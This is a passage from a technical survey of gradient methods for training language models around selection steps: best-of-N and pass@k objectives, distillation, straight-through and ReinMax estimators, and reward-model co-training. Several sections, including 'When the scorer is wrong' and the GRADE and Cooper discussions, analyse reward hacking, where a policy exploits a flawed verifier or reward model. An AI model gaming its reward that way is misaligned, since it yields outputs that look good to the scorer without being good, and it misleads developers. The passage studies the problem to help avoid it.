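where y is a winner with reward R(y), and y′ is a fresh response from the policy. It gives credit to the responses that the winner beats, as the exact formula does for losing candidates. Chow and colleagues also derive a supervised version that raises the likelihood of expert responses under the winner's distribution.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the paper gives an exact gradient. Let f be the probability that a single response fails. The gradient multiplies the score function of a correct winner by N f^(N−1)/(1 − f^N) and that of an incorrect winner by N f/(1 − f). With f = 0.8 and N = 4, these weights are 3.47 and 16. The score functions with respect to the success probability, 1 − f, are 5 for a correct winner and −1.25 for an incorrect one. Correct winners therefore contribute 0.5904 × 5 × 3.47 = 10.24, and incorrect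 winners contribute 0.4096 × (−1.25) × 16 = −8.192. The sum is 2.048, which matches the derivative of 1 − f^N, the probability that the winner is correct, with respect to 1 − f.

The update makes incorrect winners more likely because their weight is positive, and this offsets an oversized reward for the correct ones. The pseudocode in the paper subtracts the second term instead of adding it, which gives 18.432, nine times the true slope. The direction for each prompt is still right, but the subtraction multiplies the true slope by (1 + f)/(1 − f), so it inflates the weight of hard prompts much more than easy ones. Chow and colleagues cap the estimated f at 0.99, where the factor is 199.

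They also derive a variant that uses only correct winners, with a weight of N f^(N−1)(1 − f)/(1 − f^N). In the example the weight is 0.6938, and 0.5904 × 5 × 0.6938 again gives 2.048. The variant reaches the same average without the large cancelling terms.

Chow and colleagues ran experiments with Gemma 2B, a small open model, on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and on programming tasks. They distinguish best-of-N accuracy, where a learned verifier selects the response, from pass@N, the chance that at least one of N responses is correct. Pass@N equals best-of-N accuracy with a perfect verifier.

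| Measure | Base model | Best-of-N-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, best-of-32 with a learned verifier | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| MATH, pass@32 | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| HumanEval (programming), pass@16 | 61.6% | 67.1% |

Different variants produced these gains. The best-of-32 result came from using the learned verifier during training, and that variant barely improved pass@32. Standard reinforcement learning on single responses lowered pass@16 on HumanEval to 59.8%. No baseline removes only the losers' term from best-of-N training, so the results support training for the selection step but do not measure what that term adds.

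### Weighting by the effect on the outcome

Ousherovitch and Tewari treat an inference strategy as a function that maps the policy's probabilities to the probabilities of the final answer. They multiply the ordinary gradient by the derivative of this function. For pass@N, this derivative is exactly N(1 − p)^(N−1), where p is the probability that one response is correct.

The formula implies that, for a single prompt with right-or-wrong rewards, the gradient of pass@N is a positive multiple of the gradient of ordinary accuracy, so it contains no separate incentive to vary the attempts. It changes only how much each prompt counts relative to the others. With N = 8, prompts that the policy solves less than about 26% of the time count more than in ordinary training, and the rest count less. The attempts stay varied because training stops sharpening the policy on prompts that it already solves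 often enough.

For best-of-N with graded rewards, Ousherovitch and Tewari use the weight N · L(y)^(N−1). This weight follows from the exact derivative if y gains probability only from lower-scoring responses. The weight is exact for the highest-scoring response, but other responses also gain probability from higher-scoring ones.

In the three-response example, this weight gives the middle response a slope of 0.045, close to the true 0.048. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the true slope unchanged but raises the weighted estimate to 0.200. Subtracting the policy's mean reward instead, as GRPO does, gives an estimate of 0.023. The approximation fails the baseline test because its accuracy depends on where zero falls on the reward scale.

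Their first experiments fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on MATH answers. Training for pass@64 raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% and lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. In reinforcement learning, training for pass@16 raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0%. This gain is less certain because the standard errors are about two points.

Tests of the best-of-N weight used ProtGPT2, which generates protein sequences. In the first task, the reward had a modest peak at low hydrophobicity (a tendency to repel water), a penalised region in the middle and a higher peak beyond it. Standard training settled on the modest peak, with an average reward of 3.18, while training for best-of-8 found the higher one and averaged 9.82, so an approximate gradient can evidently be useful when ordinary training gets stuck. In the second task, the protein had to balance the hydrophobicity of a given input.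 Best-of-N training lowered the average reward of a single sample from 7.26 to between 5.36 and 5.82, but raised the expected best of 16 from 8.60 to about 9.8.

### Unbiased estimators for pass@k and max@k

To estimate these gradients from a limited number of responses, Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, draw n responses per prompt and average over every group of k. When rewards are graded, the same method covers max@k, the expected highest reward among k responses.

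For right-or-wrong rewards, each correct response gets a weight of k/n. Each incorrect response gets k/n times the chance that k − 1 of the other responses, picked at random, include a correct one, so it earns credit for belonging to successful groups. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) points out that this estimator steps towards some incorrect responses, and verifies that it still increases pass@k on average. Correct responses get more credit than incorrect ones, and credit that is equal for all responses cancels on average.

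The credit that cancels on average still adds noise to the gradient estimate. In their experiments, Walder and Karkhanis therefore subtract from each response's credit the highest reward among the other k − 1 members of its group. This leaves only the amount by which the response improves on the best of the others. A response then gets credit only in groups where it is the only correct one.

Takashiro and colleagues point out that these weights are never negative, so they still have an unnecessary common offset. Subtracting the average credit of the other responses, the usual remedy, biases the gradient here because each response's credit depends on which responses it competes against. In the two-response example with n = 8 and k = 4, the subtraction gives 2.27 instead of 2.05 at p = 0.2. At p = 0.9, the result is almost five times too large.

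To weight a response, MaxPO recomputes the other responses' credit with that response removed. The resulting weight is proportional to the difference between the average best reward over groups of k responses that contain it and the average over groups of k that do not. The weights in each batch sum to zero. The method needs at least k + 1 responses so that some groups can leave a response out.

For eight responses, two of them correct, and k = 4, the weights are as follows.

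| Weight before subtraction or after it | Correct response | Incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| Average over groups | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Minus the best of the other k − 1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Minus groups without the response (MaxPO) | 0.21 | −0.07 |

All three versions have the same average gradient and differ only in noise. *RSPO* (2025) derives another unbiased estimator for max@k. Takashiro and colleagues show that several other published estimators match MaxPO except for a constant factor or a division by the group's standard deviation. Because the standard deviation varies across prompts, dividing by it changes how much weight each prompt gets.

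Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 16 responses per prompt. Results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model show both the usual trade-off and an exception.

| Task | Trained for pass@1: pass@1, pass@16 | Trained for pass@8: pass@1, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 22.2%, 42.6% | 20.7%, 48.4% |
| HumanEval | 37.7%, 61.0% | 35.8%, 71.9% |
| Easy ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 2.0%, 8.2% | 26.7%, 44.5% |

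On the first two tasks, training for pass@8 slightly lowered single-response accuracy. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a set of abstract visual reasoning problems, ordinary training stalled, while training for pass@8 improved both pass@8 and single-response accuracy. The model trained for pass@8 solved 84% of the puzzles at least once during training, compared with 12% under ordinary training.

None of these estimators can learn from a prompt on which all 16 responses fail, because every weight is then zero. The pass@8 objective probably helped by giving more weight to rare successes and keeping the policy varied enough to find others. Walder and Karkhanis also trained on MATH with the pass@8 objective for 1,500 steps and then switched to pass@1. This improved pass@k for every k above 1 without reducing pass@1.

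Takashiro and colleagues compared MaxPO with the estimator Walder and Karkhanis used, training models with each for groups of two. On five mathematics benchmarks, MaxPO's average pass@256 was 5.2% higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% higher for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. By the end of the Llama runs, a proxy for gradient variance was 77% lower with MaxPO. GRPO remained competitive when the model had only a few attempts at test time. In a smaller simulation, averaging over more batches steadily reduced the error of both unbiased estimators, but the error of the version with the ordinary leave-one-out baseline stayed roughly constant.

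### Distilling best-of-N into the policy

Best-of-N distillation aims instead to make a single response as good as the winner of N responses from the original model. Its target is W₀, the winner's distribution under a frozen policy π₀. Since W₀ does not depend on θ, treating the winners as fixed omits no term from the gradient.

Dai and Du describe BOND, a distillation method by Sessa and colleagues that minimises a weighted sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences between W₀ and the policy in training. Minimising one of the two amounts to supervised fine-tuning on stored winners. In the example where the frozen policy has p = 0.2, the average update starts at 2.44. That value indicated an error when the aim was to improve the winner, but it is the exact gradient of the distillation objective. Training stops when the policy picks A 59% of the time, as often as best-of-4 did with the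 frozen policy.

Minimizing the KL divergence in the other direction is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The reward is the logarithm of a response's quantile, which is the fraction of π₀'s responses that score no higher, and the penalty's coefficient β is 1/(N − 1). The quantiles also come from the frozen policy, so they need no gradient.

Repeated distillation updates the frozen policy after each round. If every round is exact, two rounds of best-of-4 give the distribution of best-of-16, and four rounds give that of best-of-256. Dai and Du also describe WIND, which looks for the policy that this kind of process converges to. It rewards each response for its win rate against the policy. With continuous scores, a policy's average win rate against itself is always one half, so differentiating through both the policy and its opponent would give zero. Holding the opponent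 fixed, as a player in a game would, gives the useful gradient.

Distillation suits a model that will generate only one response per prompt, although a single round can at most match best-of-N from the original model. Best-of-N-aware training is meant for cases where the developer will keep drawing N responses and selecting among them.

### When the scorer is wrong

So far the scorer has ranked responses by their true quality. Suppose the policy can also produce a third response, C, which is worthless but scores 2, while A scores 1 and B scores 0. The policy samples A with probability 0.2, B with 0.79 and C with 0.01. Best-of-4 returns A, the good response, 57% of the time, and best-of-16 does so 83% of the time. But C is more likely to appear among the samples as N grows, so the rate falls to 53% for best-of-64 and 8% for best-of-256.

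Chow and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the untrained Gemma 2B model on MATH. Pass@N kept rising with N, but accuracy with the learned verifier peaked and then declined. The decline began at a smaller N when the sampling temperature was high, which makes responses more random.

Training the policy to raise the expected top score makes the problem worse. With groups of four, the expected top score has a slope of 0.054 in C's logit, so training makes C more likely, even though the winner's true quality has a slope of −0.023. Ordinary training on the average score also makes C more likely, but with a slope of only 0.018. The maximum gives more weight to rare high scores, which is how a scorer's worst overestimates appear. An unbiased max@k estimator doesn't fix this, because it estimates the gradient of the same wrong objective.

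If true quality can be checked during training, a developer can use the flawed scorer to select the winner and then reward the winner according to its true quality. The gradient then makes C less likely, because C displaces good responses. Chow and colleagues used this method in the variant that raised best-of-32 accuracy to 30.8%. Training single responses on the verifier's score did poorly, which they attribute to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the verifier's errors. Variants that selected winners by true reward during training also improved on the base model, but by much less, presumably because the policy never learned to avoid responses that the verifier overrates.

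Distillation from a frozen policy limits the damage even without access to true quality. A response can win only if it is among the N samples, so W₀(y) is at most N times π₀(y). After one round of best-of-4 distillation, C has a probability of at most 0.04. This limit no longer holds if the developer updates the frozen policy after each round, and C reaches a probability of 0.92 after four exact rounds. Training directly for the top score also has no such limit unless the developer adds one, such as a KL penalty.

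Better ranking accuracy would reduce these errors, but it does not guarantee a useful gradient. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow whenever a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy usually generates. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore make training slow. In the paper's experiments, a less accurate proxy sometimes led to better policies than the true reward because it separated the responses more widely.

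Best-of-N selection depends only on the ranking. If a scorer gives A a score of 0.01 and B a score of 0, selection still picks A whenever it is available. But at p = 0.2, the slope of the expected top score among four responses is only 0.02, while the slope of the winner's expected true quality is still 2.048. Rescaling the scores would fix this case, but it would not help if the scorer gave different scores only to responses the policy rarely generates. Razin and colleagues show that the same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another.

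## Straight-through estimators and smoothed selection

Best-of-N-aware training updates the policy and leaves the scorer fixed. A developer can also keep the candidates fixed and train the scorer, often called a reranker, on the quality of the response it picks. Suppose a prompt has N stored responses. Response i has a judged quality u_i, and the reranker, with parameters φ, gives it a score s_i. The program returns the response with the highest score. This hard argmax has zero gradient almost everywhere, so the reranker does not learn.

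### Replacing the argmax with a softmax

The simplest remedy is to train as if the program picked at random, with probabilities that favour high scores. A softmax picks response i with probability

p_i = exp(s_i/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ),

where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. The average quality, Σ p_i u_i, changes smoothly with φ, and its gradient is

(1/τ) · Cov(u_i, ∇s_i), with i drawn from the softmax.

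This is the covariance formula for a KL-penalised policy, with τ in place of β and a uniform reference. With only N candidates, we can compute the sum exactly, so the gradient has no sampling noise.

Suppose three responses have qualities of 1, 0.4 and 0, and scores of 0, 1 and 0.5. A hard argmax returns the second response, which has a quality of 0.4. The table shows how the average quality changes with each response's score.

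| Temperature | Best response | Middling response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.114 | 0.006 | −0.119 |
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.026 | −0.027 |

At τ = 1, training mainly raises the best response's score and lowers the worst's. At τ = 0.1, the softmax is close to the argmax the program will eventually use, but the gradient on the best response's score is about 400 times smaller because the softmax gives that response almost no probability.

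A high temperature causes a different problem. Suppose a reranker with one parameter φ handles two prompts, each with a good response worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. The good response outscores the bad one by φ − 1 on the first prompt and by 0.2 − 0.1φ on the second, so a hard argmax gets both right when φ is between 1 and 2. Starting from φ = 0, training with a softmax at temperature τ = 1 settles at φ = 4.7, which gets the second prompt wrong. This happens because the softmax objective keeps increasing with the margin on the first prompt, even after the argmax gets that prompt right. Training with τ = 0.1 from the same start moves φ below zero, because the first prompt's softmax objective is almost flat there. Training with τ = 1 and then lowering it to 0.1 brings φ to 1.37, which gets both prompts right. Developers often lower the temperature during training for this reason.

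### Adding noise to the scores

A softmax needs a list of candidates, but some selectors return a ranking, a path or another structure with too many possibilities to list. *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* handles these by adding noise to the scores, running an existing solver and averaging the results. If f(s) is the solver's output for scores s, ε is the size of the noise and the noise d has a density proportional to exp(−ν(d)), the derivative of the average output is

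(1/ε) · average of f(s + εd) · ∇ν(d)ᵀ.

For Gaussian noise, ∇ν(d) is d. A program can therefore estimate the derivative without differentiating the solver, by multiplying each output by the noise that produced it, averaging the products and dividing by ε. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) omits the factor 1/ε from this formula. In the two-response example, with Gaussian noise of size 0.1 on the score gap, the correct slope at a tie is 3.99, but the printed formula gives 0.399.

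With Gumbel noise, the average selection is a softmax. The Gumbel-softmax replaces the argmax in each noisy run with a softmax at temperature τ, which returns a mixture of the candidates. If A's noisy score is 0.5 higher than B's, the mixture is 62% A at τ = 1 and 99.3% A at τ = 0.1. The program passes this mixture to the next stage and differentiates the whole computation in the usual way.

The mixture introduces a bias. When A and B have equal scores and the noise has a scale of 1, the slope of the probability of picking A with respect to the score gap is 0.25. The slope of A's average share of the mixture is only 0.167 at τ = 1 and 0.248 at τ = 0.1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 nearly removes the bias but raises the standard deviation of a single run's slope from 0.07 to 0.6.

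### The straight-through estimator

Mixtures are a problem if the next stage expects a single item. The straight-through estimator uses the hard selection in the forward pass and the derivative of a smooth stand-in in the backward pass. Let D be a vector with a 1 for the selected item and 0 elsewhere, and let π be the vector of selection probabilities. The program computes

D + π − sg(π),

where sg is stop-gradient. The value is D, because the two copies of π cancel, but the derivative is that of π. If f is the loss of the next stage, the estimated gradient is f′(D) · dπ/dθ, where θ are the logits. In the Gumbel version, the Gumbel-softmax mixture takes the place of π.

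Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, studied this estimator for random on-off units that decide which parts of a network to run. Their basic version copies the gradient at the unit's output to its input, as if the unit had a derivative of 1. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the name now refers to both this version and the one that uses the derivative of the probability. For a single on-off choice, the two differ only by the positive factor p(1 − p).

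Bengio and colleagues knew that the estimator was biased but wrote that it has the right sign for a single layer of units. A small example contradicts this. Let D be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, with loss (D − 0.45)². The loss is 0.3025 when D is 1 and 0.2025 when D is 0, so the average loss is 0.2025 + 0.1p. Its slope in p is always 0.1, so the best p is 0.

The straight-through estimator uses the slope of the loss at the sampled value, which is 1.1 when D is 1 and −0.9 when D is 0. The average of these slopes over samples is 2(p − 0.45), which has the wrong sign for every p below 0.45. Training therefore settles at p = 0.45, which would be ideal if D could equal 0.45 instead of only 0 or 1.

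| Gradient used | p at rest | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.2025 |
| Straight-through | 0.45 | 0.2475 |
| Straight-through Gumbel, τ = 1 | 0.43 | 0.2458 |
| Straight-through Gumbel, τ = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.2165 |

At low temperatures, the Gumbel version improves because only runs near a tie have a noticeable derivative. Near a tie, D is 0 or 1 about equally often, so the estimator averages the slopes at the two ends, which gives the correct value of 0.1. Here it reaches p = 0 only at temperatures below about 0.07, where the estimates are very noisy.

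The plain straight-through estimator is exact when the loss is linear in D. The losses 0.2025 + 0.1D and (D − 0.45)² are equal at both D = 0 and D = 1, so they have the same true gradient, but straight-through generally gives the correct slope of 0.1 only for the linear one. The estimator's bias therefore depends on how the developer extends the loss to values that D never takes.

For the reranker, if the judged quality of every response is known, the returned quality is Σ D_i u_i, which is linear in D. The straight-through gradient is therefore identical to the softmax gradient, and there is no need to sample a selection. The straight-through estimator is worth its bias only when the next stage cannot evaluate every option, for example because many choices interact. The score-function estimator also works in that case, without bias but usually with more noise.

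### ReinMax

In *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) explain the bias and reduce it. The exact gradient depends on differences in loss between pairs of options, such as f(1) − f(0). They prove that the straight-through estimator, on average, replaces each difference with the slope of f at the starting option times the distance to the other option. This is a first-order approximation, exact only when the slope is constant between the two options.

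Their estimator, ReinMax, averages the slopes at both ends. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) notes that this approximation is exact for quadratic losses. In the example, the average slope is (1.1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.1, so training reaches p = 0.

The program still draws one option and differentiates the loss once. It then uses the result to compute the straight-through gradient twice, once with the probabilities π and once with (π + D)/2, which is halfway between π and the selected option. The ReinMax gradient is twice the halfway gradient minus half the ordinary one. In the on-off example, this multiplies the slope at D = 1 by 1/(2p) and the slope at D = 0 by 1/(2(1 − p)), so both slopes contribute equally however rarely one of them occurs.

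Those weights make ReinMax noisy when one option is rare. At p = 0.1, the estimated slope has a standard deviation of 1.8 with ReinMax and 0.6 with straight-through. REINFORCE is unbiased and has a standard deviation of 0.98, even without a baseline.

In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured the same trade-off in variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a code and reconstruct it. With codes made of four discrete choices, each with eight options, the standard deviation after 50 epochs of training was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through. Replacing the random D in the halfway point with the most likely option lowered ReinMax's standard deviation to 2.9, which confirmed the source of the noise, but added so much bias that the method did not work.

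Wang and Bui propose two less noisy versions of ReinMax. ReinMax-Rao replaces the halfway gradient with an average over several Gumbel noise draws that all lead to the selected option. ReinMax-CV uses the same average to cancel part of the noise. In theory, ReinMax-CV gives the same gradient on average as ReinMax, but in their tests its bias fell between those of ReinMax and ReinMax-Rao. They attribute this to the standard code for the averaging step, which omits one of the derivatives. Their printed formula for ReinMax-CV also lacks a factor of 2 on the halfway gradient, so with a linear loss and two options it would give a quarter of the correct slope.

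The table shows the loss on unseen images of handwritten digits after 160 epochs (lower is better).

| Estimator | 4 choices of 8 options | 24 choices of 4 options | 8 choices of 64 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 137.0 | 113.6 | 115.5 |
| Straight-through Gumbel | 128.7 | 103.8 | 106.0 |
| ReinMax | 127.3 | 102.3 | 103.4 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 126.6 | 103.3 | 102.8 |
| ReinMax-CV | 126.6 | 102.5 | 103.0 |

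One of the new versions had the lowest loss in five of the six settings tested, but the lead over ReinMax was always less than a point. ReinMax beat plain straight-through by about 10 to 12 points in these three settings. The extra noise draws make both new versions about three times slower, so a comparison at equal compute might favour ReinMax.

Wang and Bui found no better way to combine the two slopes than weighting them equally. Estimating the change in loss from its slope is numerical integration, and ReinMax uses the trapezoid rule. Simpson's rule would be more accurate, but it also requires the slope halfway between two options, where the input is not a valid selection. Another refinement would need the Hessian of the loss.

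Straight-through and ReinMax use slopes only at the options, so they miss a change that happens entirely between them. Suppose the next stage computes σ(20(D − 0.5)). Switching D from 0 to 1 raises the result from almost 0 to almost 1, but the slope at both ends is only 0.0009, so both estimators underestimate the effect by a factor of about 1,000.

*MuProp* (2015) reports that its unbiased estimator significantly outperformed the straight-through estimator on certain tasks. Wang and Bui conclude that low bias matters more in small problems and low noise in large ones.

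### Retrieval trained through its choice

Retrieval-augmented generation resembles the reranker problem, except that the selected items are documents and a language model processes several of them together. A second document that repeats the first adds little, so the quality of a set is not the sum of its documents' individual scores, and evaluating every possible set is impractical.

*Stochastic RAG* (Zamani and Bendersky, 2024) adds Gumbel noise to the retrieval scores and keeps the k highest-scoring documents, which is equivalent to drawing k documents one at a time without replacement. The backward pass uses the softmax of the noisy scores. Training maximizes the expected utility of the answer, where utility can be any measure of its agreement with a reference answer.

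The objective also has to sum over possible answers. Every 10,000 steps, the program generates 100 likely answers for each upcoming question and samples ten of them, ensuring that the correct answer is included. Their probabilities remain differentiable, but the list stays fixed until the next refresh. The method uses straight-through for the documents, an explicit sum for the answers and stop-gradient for the choice of answers to include.

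Zamani and Bendersky applied this to FiD-Light, an existing retrieval system, and improved its score on all seven datasets tested. With a 3-billion-parameter language model, the score rose from 51.1 to 53.0 on Natural Questions, from 84.0 to 87.0 on a fact-extraction task and from 84.5 to 84.8 on fact checking. They did not train the retriever on the same objective with a different gradient estimator, so the gains are stronger evidence for end-to-end training than for the straight-through estimator.

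*Gumbel Reranking* (2025) trains a reranker using the language model's loss. It treats the choice of the top k documents as a mask on the model's attention, then relaxes the mask with Gumbel noise so that the loss is differentiable in the reranker's scores.

### Backpropagating a reward into generated text

A reward model is a neural network, so we can compute how its score would change with each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the network. REINFORCE uses only the final score, without this gradient information. Passing the gradient back to the policy through the sampled tokens could indicate which words to change.

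*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) does this with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. The policy generates ordinary tokens in the forward pass, and the gradient flows from the reward model through every token to the policy's parameters. Nel trained Qwen3-4B to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model, and compared four methods after 250 steps.

| Method | Reward on test prompts | Training time |
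|---|---|---|
| Straight-through Gumbel | 0.763 | about 2 hours |
| Gumbel-softmax mixtures | 0.590 | about 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | about 1 hour |
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | 0.510 | about 1.5 hours |

The comparison uses the same number of steps for each method. In the two hours that the straight-through run took, REINFORCE could have taken about 500 steps and PPO about 330. The KL divergence from the reference policy also reached 10 to 12 with straight-through but stayed near zero with REINFORCE, so a higher learning rate for REINFORCE might have closed much of the gap.

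All the methods had a KL penalty with β = 0.1. If the plotted divergence is the one in the objective, the straight-through policy has a reward of 0.76 and a penalty of 1.0 to 1.2. Its penalised reward is then negative, while that of REINFORCE is close to 0.6. Straight-through got the higher reward, but it would have done worse than REINFORCE on the objective that both methods were supposed to maximise. The same classifier supplied the reward in training and in testing, so the result cannot show whether the text improved or the policy learned to exploit the classifier.

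Nel credits low gradient noise, with a standard deviation of 0.003 compared with 0.050 for REINFORCE. At low temperatures, the Gumbel-softmax gradient can have more variance than REINFORCE's, contrary to a proposition in the paper that it never does. With two equally likely responses worth 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.25 for REINFORCE, compared with 0.07 at τ = 1 and 0.6 at τ = 0.1 for the Gumbel-softmax. Nel's own run with mixtures had a standard deviation of 68.

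The temperature also stayed high. The schedule lowers it from 2 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped after 250, when it was still about 1.8. Liu and colleagues recommend temperatures of 1 or less for the straight-through Gumbel estimator, so the gradients in Nel's runs probably had low noise but a large bias. This bias can build up over a response, because the gradient for an early token passes through the approximations for all later ones.

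### Inputs that the reward model never saw

The reward model learned from real tokens, so its output for a mixture of tokens may be meaningless. A vector halfway between the embeddings of "safe" and "unsafe" represents neither word. The straight-through estimator gives the reward model real tokens, but applies the reward gradient at the sampled token to a distribution that may put most of its probability on other tokens.

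*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice in diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and fill in tokens in parallel. At each step, the reward gradient adjusts the probabilities of the tokens that are still masked, without changing the policy's parameters.

EntRGi blends the mixture of token embeddings with the sampled token's embedding, separately at each position. The weight on the sampled token is the entropy of the model's prediction divided by its maximum possible value. When the model is nearly certain of a token, the mixture is already close to that token's embedding, so EntRGi mostly uses the mixture. When the model is unsure, the mixture is far from any real token, so EntRGi mostly uses the sampled one. The gradient always flows through the mixture.

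Tejaswi and colleagues generated four responses per prompt with Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the reward of the best of the four responses, averaged over the prompts in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

| Input to the reward model during generation | Sampling temperature 0.1 | Sampling temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None (best-of-4) | 0.18 | 2.99 |
| Mixture | 2.19 | 3.95 |
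| Sampled token, straight-through | 2.95 | 3.62 |
| EntRGi | 3.07 | 3.91 |

Straight-through scores higher than mixtures at the low temperature and lower at the high one, while EntRGi is at or near the top at both. The differences were much smaller under a separate judge model, whose scores at temperature 0.7 were 4.15 for best-of-4, 4.22 for both mixtures and straight-through, and 4.25 for EntRGi. The judge's scores collapsed with more than four gradient steps per generation stage, a sign that the optimization was exploiting the reward model. Best-of-4 needs no reward gradients, so it could have sampled more responses with the same compute.

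Tejaswi and colleagues then fine-tuned models on guided responses, treated as fixed text. For the same number of training steps, this raised the reward by up to 70% more than diffu-GRPO, a policy-gradient method for diffusion models, but it was faster in elapsed time in only one of four settings. In both this work and GRADE, the reward gradient gives more improvement per step, but neither shows an advantage at equal compute.

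Mixtures can also fail because the finished system will use hard selections. In *GeoMotionGPT*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to convert human movement into discrete codes from a vocabulary of 512. When they trained on Gumbel-softmax mixtures without the straight-through step, late training became unstable and 323 of the codes went unused. In such cases, the biased gradient is worth accepting in order to train on the same kind of input that the system will later receive.

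Passing gradients between two models also requires them to represent tokens in compatible ways. GRADE needs a policy and a reward model with the same vocabulary. Tejaswi and colleagues relax this requirement by assigning a zero embedding to tokens missing from the reward model's vocabulary, so those tokens receive no gradient. Guidance still helped LLaDA, a diffusion model that shares only 45% to 55% of its vocabulary with the reward models tested. In fine-tuning, LLaDA's largest gain in reward was 0.52, compared with 0.90 for Dream.

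Mao, Yang and Shou (2025), in *UniRL*, found the same requirement in models that both draw and interpret images. The model draws an image from a prompt such as "a photo of three vases", then answers a question about the number of objects. The straight-through Gumbel-softmax carries the error in the answer back to the image tokens. This works for Show-o, which draws and interprets images with the same tokens. Janus draws with discrete tokens but interprets with separate continuous features. Gradients can still flow between the two, but Mao and colleagues found that they did not guide the tokens usefully and often destabilised training. For Janus, they therefore used the correctness of the answer as an ordinary reward, with no gradient through the image.

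A reward gradient can also help choose tokens even if it is not the gradient of a training objective. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses it during generation to choose tokens to insert where the model is uncertain.

### Gumbel noise with a policy gradient

Mixtures and Gumbel noise can be used without a straight-through step. In soft thinking, a language model reasons with mixtures of token embeddings instead of single tokens, and only the final answer is ordinary text. The mixtures are the model's actual intermediate steps rather than approximations of discrete steps. Without added noise, they are deterministic, so a policy gradient has no random choices to reinforce.

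Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, add Gumbel noise to the log-probability of each token and form the mixture from the noisy values with a softmax. They treat the noisy values themselves as the random draw. If g_i is the noisy value for token i and p_i its probability, the log-density of the draw is

Σ [−(g_i − log p_i) − exp(−(g_i − log p_i))].

The program can differentiate this formula with respect to the policy's parameters and weight the result by how good the final answer was, as GRPO does for ordinary tokens. It never differentiates the reward, so an answer checker that returns only right or wrong is enough. The score function covers all the tokens in the mixture, whereas for ordinary tokens it starts from the single token drawn.

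Zheng and colleagues compared this with GRPO on ordinary tokens, using three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy on a single attempt was only 0.13 percentage points higher than with GRPO, but the chance of solving a problem in 32 attempts was 2.19 points higher. Part of that gap arose because GRPO left two of the models with lower 32-attempt scores than they had before training.

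Unfamiliar inputs remained a problem even without the straight-through bias. Training collapsed when Zheng and colleagues raised the softmax temperature from 0.1 to 0.25, which makes the mixtures more even, or when they stopped excluding unlikely tokens. In both cases, the KL divergence from the reference policy rose sharply. They think the mixtures fell outside the range of embeddings that the model learned to handle in pretraining.

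## Alternating updates and preference data from the policy being trained

Most systems that train a reward model and a policy together alternate between updating the two and pass no gradient between them. They sample responses from the current policy and update the reward model on those responses while the policy is frozen. They then freeze the reward model and use its rewards to update the policy.

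Let ℓ(φ, θ) be the reward model's loss on responses from a policy with parameters θ, and let J(θ, φ) be the policy's objective. The reward update uses ∂ℓ/∂φ and omits (∂ℓ/∂θ) · (dθ/dφ), which is present because changing the reward model changes the policy, and therefore the responses the reward model is trained on. The policy update uses ∂J/∂θ and omits (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ/dθ), which is present because different responses would train a different reward model.

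### Two systems that alternate

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on mathematics problems using a reward model that also takes the reference answer as input. In each iteration, the policy generates 16 solutions per problem, and GRPO updates it using the reward model's scores. Cooper then picks a solution that a rule-based checker accepts, and an assistant model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. A Bradley-Terry loss trains the reward model to score the original above the rewrite.

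The checker suits this job because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. In a preliminary test, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, although it accepted only 63% of all correct solutions.

Cooper's reward update omits the effect of φ on the policy that writes the solutions. Through the policy, φ affects which correct solutions enter the pairs, what the assistant produces from them, and which problems yield a pair, since the program skips the rest. The policy update omits the effect of the policy's solutions on the next reward model. The checker does not depend on φ, so the labels add no further term.

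The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The paper reports an average of 38.9% for Qwen with the frozen reward model, but the five scores beside it average 29.2%, so the collapse was worse than reported. The collapse began around step 120, as the frozen model's scores for the policy's solutions rose to nearly 1. Under Cooper, the reward model's scores stayed around 0.5, and its accuracy on a separate benchmark stayed at about 89.7%.

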